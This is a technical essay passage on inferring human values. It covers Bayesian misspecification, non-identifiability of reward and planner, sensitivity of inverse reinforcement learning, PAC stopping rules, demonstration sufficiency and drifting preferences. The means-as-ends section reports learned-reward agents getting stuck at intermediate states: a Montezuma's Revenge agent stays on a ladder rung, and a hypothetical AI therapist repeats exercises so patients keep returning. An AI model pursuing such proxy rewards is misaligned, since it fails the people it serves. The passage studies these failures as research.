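This is also the difference between the two relative entropies, 0.31 for the first hypothesis and 0.38 for the second. If the hypotheses start out equally probable, the expected log-odds after 200 calls are about 14, which corresponds to odds of more than a million to one in favour of a false hypothesis.

The error also makes the assistant overestimate how strongly she prefers taking calls. Under the exponential choice rule with β = 1, someone who takes 90% of the calls values taking a call 2.2 units more than declining it. For someone who takes 60%, the difference is 0.4 units. The assistant is therefore almost certain of a preference more than five times as strong as her real one.

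The log-odds move up and down so much with each call that 200 calls don't guarantee this outcome. In about 30% of cases, she takes 116 calls or fewer, and the evidence then favours the 20% hypothesis. After 2,000 calls, the evidence favours that hypothesis in only about 4% of cases.

If two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers a learner whose only hypotheses are rates of 20% and 80%. If the true rate is 50%, an ordinary run of 55 calls taken and 45 declined gives odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, in favour of 80%. The reverse gives the same odds in favour of 20%. Over an endless series of calls, the favoured hypothesis changes infinitely often, and the learner is usually very confident in the current one. The same paper describes a 2007 result by Grünwald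 and Langford for an infinite class, in which the posterior keeps moving from one bad hypothesis to another forever.

An assistant's own actions can also cause this kind of switching. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to learners whose actions affect what they observe, so that the closest hypothesis depends on those actions. Suppose the assistant puts all calls through while it believes the 90% hypothesis, and only morning calls while it believes the 20% one. If the person takes 80% of morning calls but only 40% of calls overall, the evidence the assistant collects while believing either hypothesis favours the other. It will switch between them forever, even though the person's habits never change.

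### Her wishes or her planning

The hypotheses can also be wrong about how a person's values lead to her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, including all her biases. An assistant sees only the policy. If someone scrolls on her phone past midnight every night, for example, all of these pairs fit:

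| How she plans | What she wants |
|---|---|
| badly, giving in to temptation | to sleep |
| well | to scroll |
| by fixed habit, whatever she wants | nothing |
| one step ahead, taking the best action | to do whatever she in fact does |
| one step ahead, taking the worst action | to avoid whatever she in fact does |

Their argument has four premises:

1. The most that her behaviour could ever reveal is her complete policy.
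2. Every reward function fits that policy, given a suitable planner.
3. Some absurd pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
4. The pair that people would find reasonable is considerably more complicated.

If these are true, neither her behaviour nor a preference for simple explanations will lead the assistant to the reasonable pair. Watching her in more environments doesn't help, because the planner can also fit whatever she does there. Whatever the assistant does on her behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

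The second premise is easy to prove, since a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs her policy will fit any reward function. For the third, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. Applying the planner to the reward function in any such program yields her policy. A few more lines then turn the policy into any of the last three pairs in the table. The shortest programs for these pairs are therefore at most a few lines longer than the one for the simplest pair that fits.

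The fourth premise is a conjecture. To support it, they point out that a reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is in every situation, and that people disagree about what counts as irrational. Nobody has found a simple recipe for extracting such a pair from behaviour. These points show that the reasonable pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than her policy. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour represents what she wants and plans badly for it. Any absurd pair would then have to contain that program plus something more, so the reasonable pair would be the simplest. An argument like theirs would also seem to show that physicists can't use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe.

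Even if this reply succeeds, a preference for simplicity does little to rule out a reversed reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves her behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. A strict preference for short programs might still favour the right pair, but the reversed pair could be shorter in another programming language. The comparison with physics is also imperfect, because two theories that make the same predictions in every experiment serve a physicist equally well, whereas an assistant that believes she wants to scroll will act differently from one that believes she wants to sleep.

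Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the assistant needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about her reward function or her planner that it can't learn by observing her. Asking her isn't enough by itself, because her answer is more behaviour to interpret. They cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions. They also argue that people must already share some normative assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

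The most common assumption is that a person is noisily rational, meaning that she usually does what is best but errs at random. A system that assumes this will infer that someone who scrolls every night wants to scroll. A weaker assumption is that she has particular biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, and the system infers their strength along with her preferences. Another approach is to study how she plans when her goal is obvious. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a server in a game who gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, which makes it easier to infer the server's beliefs. An assistant could learn how a person plans in games and assume that she plans her evenings in the same way. In 2019, Shah and others tried learning the behavioural model and the reward function in two separate steps, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification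 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that they ran into significant practical difficulties.

### Which errors do the standard models tolerate?

If every usable assumption about how a person plans is somewhat false, it matters how much a false assumption distorts the inferred values. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which false assumptions still let a learner with unlimited data infer a good enough reward function. They count it as good enough if it has the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

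| What the learner assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| she always acts optimally | none | none |
| she follows the exponential rule | any, if she takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | only a wrong β |

The exponential rule can therefore be somewhat wrong and still meet the weaker standard. If the person is more careless in the evening than in the morning, the learner still identifies what is best for her. But the condition fails if temptation makes her choose scrolling most often when sleep would be better.

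None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what the person's actions lead to. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that this is not guaranteed. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank policies the same way. However small the error in the discount factor, there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is below 0.5, and two reward functions that far apart are almost unrelated.

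Potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only at the discount factor it uses. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.90 but the assistant assumes 0.91. The assistant's reward function could include 910 extra points for opening her calendar and a loss of 1,000 points one step later. At 0.91 these cancel exactly, so her behaviour gives the assistant no evidence against including them. At 0.90 the later loss counts for only 900, so anyone who plans for her with this reward function and her real discount factor will count a spurious bonus of 10 points for opening the calendar. Larger potentials can make this bonus arbitrarily large.

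Small errors in the observed policy can do similar damage. Two people with opposite but very weak preferences between tea and coffee can behave almost identically, with one choosing tea 50.1% of the time and the other 49.9%. Skalse and Abate prove that every behavioural model that varies continuously with the reward function has this problem. However, their measure of error ignores the strength of preferences, so it counts mistaking one person's preferences for the other's as the largest possible error, even if neither would much mind getting the wrong drink.

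These are worst-case results, and a learner that considers only a restricted set of reward functions may avoid some of them if the set includes the true one. According to Skalse and Abate, experiments by Chan and others in 2021 confirmed that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but also found that the errors could shrink as the models became more accurate.

### Treating means as ends

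A small error about how people choose can lead to the worst possible behaviour. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a learner that can't distinguish what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy.

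The paper's main example has three states, and an agent can move or stay in each step. The table uses a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a 1% chance that a move from the ordinary state takes the agent to the means state.

| State | What moving does | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | leads to the means 1% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| means | leads to the goal | −1 | 97.1 |
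| goal | leads back to the ordinary state | 100 | 99.0 |

The learned rewards come from a standard method in which people compare single steps. The method assumes that people judge a step by its immediate reward, but in the paper's model they also count the future rewards they anticipate. Since the means leads straight to the goal, people rate it almost as highly as the goal itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward of each state equals its long-run value, up to a constant that makes no difference.

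An agent given the true rewards always moves and earns an average of 0.97 per step. Under the learned rewards, moving seems to earn about 1.9 per step and staying at the means seems to earn 97.1. The agent therefore stays at the means forever, and its true average is −1, the lowest possible. Even if the only error were a reward of 5 for the means, the agent would still stay there. By the general theorem, if the learned reward mixes in any fixed share of long-run value, however small, the agent gets stuck whenever the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to return to.

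The theorem covers only this three-state example, but something similar has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. In 2018, Ibarz and others trained an agent on a learned reward function, and the agent reached the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A system that learned to value the one-minute exercises might repeat them indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming.

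### Can the learner detect that its class is wrong?

The posterior is a poor guide to whether a person's true values are missing from the hypothesis class, because it only compares the hypotheses with each other. Suppose an assistant considers two hypotheses, that a person takes 90% of her mother's calls or that she takes 20%. If she takes 120 of 200 calls, the assistant gives the 90% hypothesis odds of more than a million to one. Yet the predicted totals were about 180 and 40 calls, with standard deviations of about 4 and 6, so each prediction is off by 14 standard deviations. An assistant that compares its predictions with the actual total will notice that both hypotheses are false.

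The learner could also start with a vague extra hypothesis, for example that she takes some other fixed share of the calls, with every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. Even with an initial probability of one in a million, this hypothesis would be far more probable than the others after the 200 calls. But it could also be false. She might take every call on three evenings out of five and none on the others. The total would still fit the hypothesis, so the learner would find the error only by comparing different evenings.

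Some models fit the data well even when they are false. In a single environment, the exponential rule fits any person who takes every action at least occasionally. As Skalse and Abate note, there are always values for her actions that produce exactly the observed frequencies, and a reward function that produces those values. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that she follows the rule.

A second environment makes the rule testable. With 50 states and 4 actions, two policies supply 300 independent numbers. A reward function has only 200, so it generally can't match them all unless the model is right. A bad fit still doesn't show whether the model is wrong about her discount factor, her beliefs or her errors. If the assistant then allows any planner, it can again fit both environments perfectly, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann give.

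The learner that confuses means with ends also fits its data perfectly, as long as people compare only single steps. A longer comparison would expose the error, such as a choice between ten steps spent at the means and ten steps that go from the means to the goal and then wait in the ordinary state. By the paper's model of choice, people would almost always pick the second, while the learned reward predicts the first. The learner needs these longer comparisons because more single-step ones would only make it more confident in the wrong reward.

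Learners that treat each answer as a hard constraint can also rule out the true reward function. Lazzati and Metelli assume that the true function satisfies every constraint, and their worst-case guarantee depends on this assumption. If it is false, the constraints may contradict each other, which would reveal the error, but they may instead leave a small set of candidates that excludes the true function.

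This could happen in the binary search for how much a person minds the assistant's archiving her newsletters unread. The true value is −0.3, and the assistant starts with a range from −1 to 1. If she answers the first question wrongly, the range becomes 0 to 1, which excludes the true value. Her later answers are all correct, and each one halves the range towards 0. After ten questions, the assistant concludes that the value is within 0.001 of 0.001. The only sign of the mistake is that her last nine answers all pointed the same way, which would happen about once in 250 times if every value from 0 to 1 were equally likely. Asking the first question again would probably reveal the mistake, but a learner that assumes she never errs has no reason to repeat it.

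## Statistical rules for deciding that the evidence suffices

A learner that has to be exactly right, for everyone in its class and on every stream, can seldom tell when to stop. Statisticians relax these demands by letting the learner be slightly wrong and occasionally fail. They also assume that the evidence comes from a random process rather than being presented in whatever order the person likes. The learner then often has a number of observations after which it may stop, which Gold's framework does not provide.

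The usual statistical guarantee is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The designer chooses a tolerable error ε and failure probability δ. After a certain number of observations, the learner's conjecture is guaranteed to have an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

### A deadline for a finite class

Suppose acts come up at random, independently and with the same probabilities each time, and the person labels each one "fine" or "objectionable". The *error* of a conjecture is the probability that it gets the next label wrong. The class contains *N* sets, including hers, and the assistant conjectures any set that fits all the labels so far.

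A set with an error above ε fits one random label with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits *n* of them with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ε*n*). The class contains at most *N* such sets. The probability that any of them still fits after *n* labels is therefore at most *N*e^(−ε*n*), and this is no more than δ once

*n* ≥ (1/ε) ln(*N*/δ).

If the class contains the set of multiples of *k* for each *k* from 1 to 1,000, with ε = 5% and δ = 1%, then *n* must be at least 20 × ln(100,000), which rounds up to 231 labels. A class a thousand times larger would need only 138 more, because *n* grows with the logarithm of the class size *N*.

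The number 231 doesn't depend on which of the thousand sets is hers. Lin calls convergence *uniform* if the same amount of evidence is enough in every world the assumptions allow, and the PAC guarantee is a probabilistic version of this.

After 231 labels, the assistant may still hold the wrong set. If she objects to all multiples of 6 but odd multiples of 6 hardly ever come up, the assistant can conjecture the multiples of 12 and its error will be tiny. It also cannot tell whether its 231 labels were among the unlucky 1%.

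### When the sample size depends on the person

Suppose she has finitely many objections and the assistant wants exactly the right set. Every act she objects to has some chance of coming up, but the assistant doesn't know how small that chance is. If she objects to acts 3, 7 and 12, and act 12 comes up once in a thousand times, the assistant needs about 3,000 labels for a 95% chance of hearing about it. If act 12 comes up once in 100,000 times, it needs about 300,000. Some number of labels is enough for each person, but no stopping rule works for everyone.

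To see why, suppose that a rule announces the right set with probability at least 95% for every person. For someone who objects only to acts 3 and 7, and for whom act 12 never comes up, the rule must announce {3, 7} within some fixed number of labels with probability at least 94%. Then take a second person who also objects to act 12, but for whom it comes up so rarely that she has a 99% chance of not meeting it within that many labels. The rule wrongly announces {3, 7} for her with probability at least 93%.

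This is the same argument as the one against finite identification, with rare events in place of long silences. Assuming that the evidence is random isn't enough to give a stopping time. Charikar and colleagues report that a learner's chance of a wrong guess can shrink exponentially, but that doesn't give a stopping time either, because the rate depends on the person whose values are being learned.

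The tolerance ε solves this problem, since missing an objection that matters once in 100,000 times adds almost nothing to the error. But for the class of all finite sets, the assistant still can't set in advance how many labels will be enough. If a million acts are equally likely and she objects to an arbitrary half of them, then after a thousand labels the assistant would still have to guess about nearly all of the others.

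The assistant can use the data to decide when to stop, by testing each conjecture on labels that arrive after it adopts that conjecture. A conjecture with an error above ε matches all *m* new labels with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. To account for the many conjectures it may test, the assistant can allow its *k*th conjecture a failure probability of δ/(*k*(*k* + 1)), which keeps the total failure probability at or below δ.

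This makes a year without revisions some statistical evidence for the current conjecture. Suppose the assistant receives one random label a day, revises its conjecture at the first mismatch, and is now on its 40th conjecture. After 365 matches, with δ = 5%, it can conclude that the conjecture's error is no more than about 2.8%. This bound covers only acts that come up the way they did that year. It also requires labels, since objections alone can't show that a conjecture is too large.

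### Asking whether the demonstrations suffice

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) gives a robot a way to decide for itself when its teacher can stop giving demonstrations. The paper defines *demonstration sufficiency* as having a policy whose regret, given the demonstrations so far, is at most ε with probability at least α. Regret is the value that the policy loses compared with the best policy for the person's true reward. Since raw reward has no natural units, the paper divides this loss by the loss of a policy that acts at random, so that 0 is as good as the best policy and 1 is as bad as acting at random.

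The robot doesn't know the true reward, so it can't compute its true regret. It uses Bayesian IRL, which keeps a posterior over reward functions, and repeats these steps after each demonstration:

1. It finds the most probable reward function and adopts the best policy for it.
2. It draws many reward functions at random from the posterior.
3. For each one, it computes the regret its policy would have if that reward were the true one.
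4. It sorts these regrets and finds a level that, at α = 0.95, about 95% of them don't exceed.
5. If this level is at most ε, it tells the person that it has seen enough.

The level in step 4 is the *value-at-risk*. Because the robot has only a sample from the posterior, it picks a slightly higher regret from the sorted list. With 1,000 draws, the paper's formula selects the 961st smallest regret instead of the 950th, so the result is an upper bound on the value-at-risk with 95% confidence.

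Value-at-risk does not measure how bad the remaining cases are. Suppose the calendar is down, 970 of the 1,000 draws are the chore reward, and the other 30 are the hobby reward. The robot's policy is to reply at once. Its regret is 0 under the chore reward and 2 under the hobby reward, twice as bad as acting at random. The 961st smallest regret is 0, so the robot declares it has seen enough, whatever the threshold.

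### Three stopping rules compared

Trinh and colleagues compared their bound with two rules adapted from supervised learning. The *patience* rule stops when the robot's policy has stayed the same over *p* consecutive demonstrations. The *validation-set* rule holds back every *i*th demonstration and stops when the policy chooses the demonstrated action in every held-back case. They tried *p* from 1 to 5, *i* from 3 to 7, and regret thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 with α = 0.95.

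They ran the rules in four simulated environments:

- Gridworld, where a robot moves between squares with different rewards on its way to a goal.
- Driving, where a car chooses its lane on a looping road with traffic and dirt patches at the sides.
- Lunar Lander, where the task is to land a craft on the moon.
- Lavaworld, where the robot has to reach a goal smoothly while avoiding a pit of lava.

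The first two have finitely many states, and the other two are continuous. The simulated teacher picked starting states at random and acted optimally from there.

A rule's F1 score is 1 if it never stops too early and never continues when the policy is already good enough. In the two finite environments, the regret bound's F1 score was close to 1.00 at every threshold, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation-set rule. The patience rule needed fewer still, with a median difference of 12%, but its F1 score was much lower. In the continuous environments, the regret bound needed fewer demonstrations than either of the other rules. Its F1 scores there were statistically significantly higher than the patience rule's, but not significantly different from the validation-set rule's, so its main advantage over the validation-set rule is saving the teacher's time.

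In a separate test with imperfect teachers, the bound's accuracy stayed above 95% until around 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, but the share of false declarations stayed below 5% only until around 20% were. When the robot could request the next demonstration at the state with the highest bound on its loss, it needed about 13% fewer states. A variant of the method that stops when the robot is confident of beating an existing policy by a given percentage scored between 0.95 and 1.00.

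Eleven people then taught the robot in Gridworld and Driving without being told which rule was in use. The threshold was 0.3, *p* was 3 and *i* was 5. Afterwards they rated the learned policy from 1 to 5.

| Environment and measure | Regret bound | Patience | Validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, share of states demonstrated | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Gridworld, rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
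| Driving, share of states demonstrated | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Driving, rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The differences in the share of states were significant, but the differences in ratings were not, which is unsurprising with eleven people. The patience rule no longer had the one advantage it had in simulation. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people chose more informative demonstrations than the random simulated teacher did, which would let the rule based on the bound stop sooner. Informative demonstrations may also have kept changing the robot's policy, which would make the patience rule stop later.

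### Why patience is the wrong thing to measure

The theory of identification in the limit gives no support, at any value of *p*, for the patience rule's assumption that a conjecture is final once it has stopped changing. A teacher can show *p* demonstrations that repeat what the robot has already seen, and then show something new. She may do this unintentionally. If each demonstration has a 20% chance of changing the policy, three in a row will leave it unchanged about half the time.

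Trinh and colleagues agree that the rule depends on whether the policy is stable, not on how well it performs, and they note that a stable policy "may just mean that consecutive demonstrations convey very similar information". With the regret bound, redundant or ambiguous demonstrations leave many different rewards probable, so the computed regret stays high and the robot keeps asking for more. In a small experiment, the robot requested more demonstrations when they were more ambiguous.

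Waiting longer would help only if the robot also checked its predictions. The 365 matches in the earlier calculation count as evidence because each label could have refuted the conjecture.

### What the regret bound assumes

The robot's 95% is a posterior probability, and it is only as good as the model that produced it. The model has four main assumptions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, and the robot and the person share these features.
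- The person follows the exponential choice rule, applied to the long-run value of each action, with a known β.
- Before any demonstrations, all combinations of weights are equally probable.
- The robot can work out good policies for its environment, and it will act in the environment for which it computed the regret.

If someone cares about something that isn't among the features, her true reward is missing from the class. The posterior can then concentrate on a false reward, so that the computed regret shrinks towards zero while the true regret stays the same. The posterior may also swing forever between two false rewards, as the odds do in an example in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), and the robot could then declare the evidence sufficient for one reward and later for the other.

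Even if every assumption about the person's reasoning is true, the 95% is an average over people whose rewards follow the prior distribution, so it isn't guaranteed for each of them. The robot may nearly always stop too early for some people with unusual values.

### Sample sizes for inverse reinforcement learning

Older guarantees for IRL give a number of demonstrations in advance, without a prior. Trinh and colleagues worked out what two of them, by Abbeel and Ng (2004) and by Syed and Schapire (2007), would demand in a set of gridworlds at 95% confidence:

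| Guarantee | Regret of at most 0.1 | Regret of at most 0.3 | Regret of at most 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 1,624,056 | 180,451 | 64,963 |
| Syed and Schapire | 3,654,126 | 406,014 | 146,166 |

It is impractical to give a robot 64,963 demonstrations to make it half as bad as one that acts at random. The guarantees require so many because they use a general inequality that holds for any pattern of behaviour, however unhelpful. The number required also grows with 1/ε², so halving the threshold ε quadruples it.

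In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and a person who acts with a known degree of randomness. They prove that the squared error in the weights and a measure of how far the learned behaviour diverges from the person's both shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrated courses of action. Earlier results on the excess error of IRL had shown only 1/√*n*. To cut an error tenfold, a learner needs ten times the data at the fast rate and a hundred times at the slow one. In deterministic environments, when the true reward is such a weighted sum, no method can do better on the weights, apart from logarithmic factors.

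The theorem scales the error in the weights by *curvature*, which is how sharply the fit to her behaviour worsens as a weight moves away from its best value. A weight that her behaviour hardly reveals has low curvature, so a large mistake about it adds little to the measured error. If the curvature for a weight is 0.01, a squared error of 0.0001 on this scale allows that weight to be off by 0.1.

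The theorem also applies only once the number of demonstrations exceeds a minimum, which grows as the curvature at the target shrinks, and the learner doesn't know the target. Another version of the theorem drops this minimum but has a larger bound. The paper therefore establishes how quickly a learner improves, but getting a stopping time from it also requires a lower limit on the curvature from elsewhere. If her reward isn't in the class, the guarantee applies instead to the reward in the class that fits her best.

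Alberto Metelli and others have applied the PAC definition to the feasible set, which contains the rewards that fit the person's behaviour. They guarantee that the learner's estimate of this set is close to the true set with high probability. The guarantees don't identify which of these rewards is hers, so even a perfect estimate could contain both the chore reward and the hobby reward.

### Testing requirements instead of inferring a reward

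*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) proposed a form of PAC learning that needs no single true reward. Its *Aligned-PAC* framework represents what people want as a large collection of requirements, each with a loss, a distribution of situations in which it applies, and a threshold for acceptable average loss. For example, one requirement might be that an assistant delivers at most 10% of the messages that can wait during a quiet evening.

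Separate thresholds stop a system from trading one requirement against another. A self-driving system trained to imitate people can improve its average score by predicting routine driving more accurately, even if it gets worse at rare hazards. If hazards have their own requirement and distribution of situations, better lane-keeping can't compensate for collisions.

Their simplest certificate treats the requirements themselves as a random sample. An evaluator draws *n* requirements that played no part in training, tests the finished system on *k* new situations for each, and accepts it only if it passes every one. With losses between 0 and 1, the evaluator needs

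*n* ≥ 2 ln(1/δ)/ε and *k* ≥ ln 2/(2γ²),

where γ is a margin by which the system may exceed a threshold. For ε = 5%, δ = 5% and γ = 0.1, this means 120 requirements with 35 situations each, or 4,200 tests in all. A requirement that the system violates by more than 0.1 has at least an even chance of showing up as a failure in 35 situations. If the system violates more than 5% of requirements by that much, each draw has at least a 2.5% chance of exposing it, and the chance that it passes all 120 is below 5%.

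This means that a bad system would pass less than 5% of the time, not that a system that passes is 95% likely to be good. A good system can also fail, because if its true loss is exactly at the threshold, its measured loss over 35 tests will often be slightly higher. The certificate applies only to the system as it was before the test. If the designers adjust the assistant after it fails, they need new tests or a more careful analysis, and an assistant that revises its conjecture every week would in principle need a new certificate every week.

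Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also define a *mis-alignment gap*, which is how much worse a system does on the whole population of requirements than on those used in training. Estimating the gap to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² new requirements, and they prove that no method can do better in the worst case. A small gap is reassuring only if the system also does well in training, because a system that fails every requirement also has a gap of zero.

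All of this depends on the distribution from which the evaluator draws the requirements. If it includes none about funerals, the 120 tests contain no evidence about funerals. Many near-copies of one requirement also add little evidence. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show how to check, after training, whether a system satisfies requirements it wasn't trained on. They leave open the harder half of the problem, which is when training on some requirements makes a system satisfy others. They also leave open how to construct a faithful distribution.

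### Certain of one's own convergence

A Bayesian learner with a prior over all the possibilities seems to have a further assurance. Under standard assumptions, its own prior gives probability 1 to its eventually reaching the truth about any question that the full stream of evidence would settle. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that this is a defect. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

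The question in Kelly and Schulte's demon argument was whether a person who labels the acts in order objects to only finitely many. A prior is *open-minded* if, whatever the labels so far, some continuation would raise its probability for "finitely many" to at least one half and another would bring it below one half. A person who plays the demon can keep that probability crossing one half forever by alternating between the two kinds of continuation. If a prior isn't open-minded, then after some sequence of labels its probability stays on one side of one half whatever labels follow, and it is wrong about people who give those labels but for whom the other answer is true. Every prior therefore fails for infinitely many possible people.

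For an open-minded prior, these failures are also typical, in the sense that the people for whom the probability settles form a *meagre* set, which mathematicians regard as negligibly small. A set of people is meagre if, when two players build a person's labels by taking turns to add a finite run, the second player can always keep the result outside the set. Here the second player can do this by using each turn to push the probability above one half and back below it. Yet the prior assigns this meagre set probability 1.

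Belot's complaint is that Bayesians can't admit that their method fails on this question. He doesn't blame them for the failure itself, because any other method fails in the same way. Someone might choose a prior as the best available and still think it could fail, but every prior for this problem gives failure probability 0. He concludes that Bayesianism goes wrong by "forbidding a reasonable epistemological modesty". *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) points out that even an agent whose prior excludes the truth gives probability 0 to the data on which it would fail to converge.

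Belot argues against dismissing the failures as far-fetched sceptical scenarios that deserve a probability of 0, because they are ordinary sequences of labels and the evidence eventually refutes every false one. He also thinks it can be reasonable to believe that no finite record would settle such a question, which counts against forbidding open-minded priors. Forbidding them would still leave a related problem that affects every prior. A Bayesian who forecasts the probability of snow each day is certain that her forecasts will match the frequencies in the long run, but Belot's companion paper, *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), shows that every such forecaster's forecasts typically fail to match them.

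Other critics reject Belot's measure of size. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the share of heads approaches one half with probability 1, but the sequences for which this happens form a meagre set. A rule against giving probability 1 to meagre sets would therefore forbid believing that a coin is fair. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, accept the example but think it doesn't defeat Belot's argument, because he needs only the weaker premise that modesty is sometimes *permissible*, and a Bayesian has to deny even that.

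Their own defence, which extends a proposal from 2016, is to give up *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities holds is the sum of their separate probabilities. Without this rule, some priors do give a positive probability to their own failure. The rule is also open to doubt for another reason. If a person objects to all but one of an infinite list of acts, an assistant might want to treat every act as equally likely to be the exception. Countable additivity rules this out, since infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either 0 or infinity.

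Giving up countable additivity affects whether the assistant can judge in advance how many labels will be enough. As Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) explain in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, if a countably additive posterior is certain to converge to the truth, it does so at a uniform speed, except in a set of cases whose probability can be made as small as one likes. A Bayesian of the usual kind can therefore fix a number of labels by which it expects, with any chosen probability below 1, to be close to the truth. If the assistant gives probability 1/2 to act 0 being the exception, 1/4 to act 1, 1/8 to act 2 and so on, it expects to find the exception within ten labels with probability 99.9%. If it instead treats all acts as equally likely, which countable additivity rules out, it is still certain to find the exception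 eventually, but it gives probability 0 to finding it within any fixed number of labels. Khan and colleagues also refute a 2021 theorem that was supposed to identify exactly which priors keep the uniform speed, so how much of the guarantee survives without countable additivity is partly open again.

Simon Huttegger's reply, *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022), keeps the usual rules but looks at large, finite numbers of observations. An assistant that is certain of success in the limit can still assign a substantial probability to being wrong after 231 labels, or after six years. This much weakens Belot's charge for an assistant that has to act at some finite time. But the assistant computes that probability from the same prior, so if the prior gives almost no weight to people like its user, the computed risk will be low for her too. A test on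 new labels could still expose the mistake.

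## Values that change while they are being learned

Gold's definition pairs each stream of evidence with one set, so a person modelled this way keeps the same set forever. Later theorists made the same assumption. In an essay in Earman's collection *Inference, Explanation, and Other Frustrations* (1992), Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly consider many possible worlds, but each stream of evidence comes from only one. Amin and colleagues assume that the person's own part of the reward "remains the same across all tasks", and their limit on the learner's mistakes depends on that assumption.

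If a person's values can change while the assistant is learning them, a certificate that it has identified them can stop being valid. If the assistant knows that she objects to exactly three acts, it can announce {3, 7, 12} with certainty once she has objected to acts 3, 7 and 12. If she later stops minding act 12 and begins to mind act 20, the announcement becomes false, even though the evidence for it was sound.

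Identification by enumeration also fails, because it looks for a set that fits every label so far. If she labels act 14 "objectionable" in spring and "fine" in autumn, no set fits both labels, so the learner rejects even the set that matches her current values. A learner for changing values has to discard some labels that were correct when she gave them.

### When the changes come to an end

Suppose the person changes her values only finitely often and keeps relabelling every act. A learner can then ignore all but the latest label for each act. After *n* labels, it looks through the first *n* sets in its list and adopts the first one that fits all the latest labels. If none fits, it keeps its old conjecture.

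The list in the table has four entries, in this order: no acts, every act, the multiples of 6, and the even numbers. The person objects to the even numbers for the first four labels, and then only to the multiples of 6.

| New labels | Latest label "objectionable" | Latest label "fine" | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 8 and 10 objectionable, 7 fine | 6, 8, 10 | 7 | even numbers |
| 8 fine | 6, 10 | 7, 8 | even numbers (no set fits) |
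| 10 fine | 6 | 7, 8, 10 | multiples of 6 |

In the second row, the label for act 10 is out of date. When her values last change, only finitely many acts have labels, and each of those acts eventually comes up again. Once they all have, the latest labels are all correct, so they permanently rule out each wrong set that comes before the target in the list. The learner therefore converges on her final values.

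But the assistant cannot certify that it has converged or that her values have stopped changing, because she could change her mind tomorrow whatever she has said so far. This is true even with only two candidate sets, where one label could identify the right set if her values were fixed. A known limit on the number of changes would help. If the assistant knows that her values change at most once, and she has already changed her label for act 8 from "objectionable" to "fine", all her later labels describe her final values. With only four candidate sets, those labels will eventually rule out all but one.

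Objections alone wouldn't be enough for convergence, even if she kept repeating every objection she still had. Suppose she objects either to act 3 only or to acts 3 and 7, and the only possible change is that she drops her objection to act 7. She objects to act 7 once, then keeps repeating her objection to act 3. The learner must eventually conjecture "only act 3", because she may have dropped her objection to act 7. As soon as it does, she objects to act 7 again and goes back to repeating her objection to act 3. If this cycle continues forever, the learner returns to the wrong conjecture infinitely often, even though her values never changed.

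### When the changes never end

If her values keep changing forever, there is no final set to identify. Success then has to mean *tracking*, or staying close to her current values most of the time. In *Predictive Learning Models for Concept Drift*, Case, Jain and colleagues (1998) study targets that may change infinitely often but, after each change, stay the same for some minimum period, which they call the *permanence*. One of their measures of success is how often the learner's predictions are correct.

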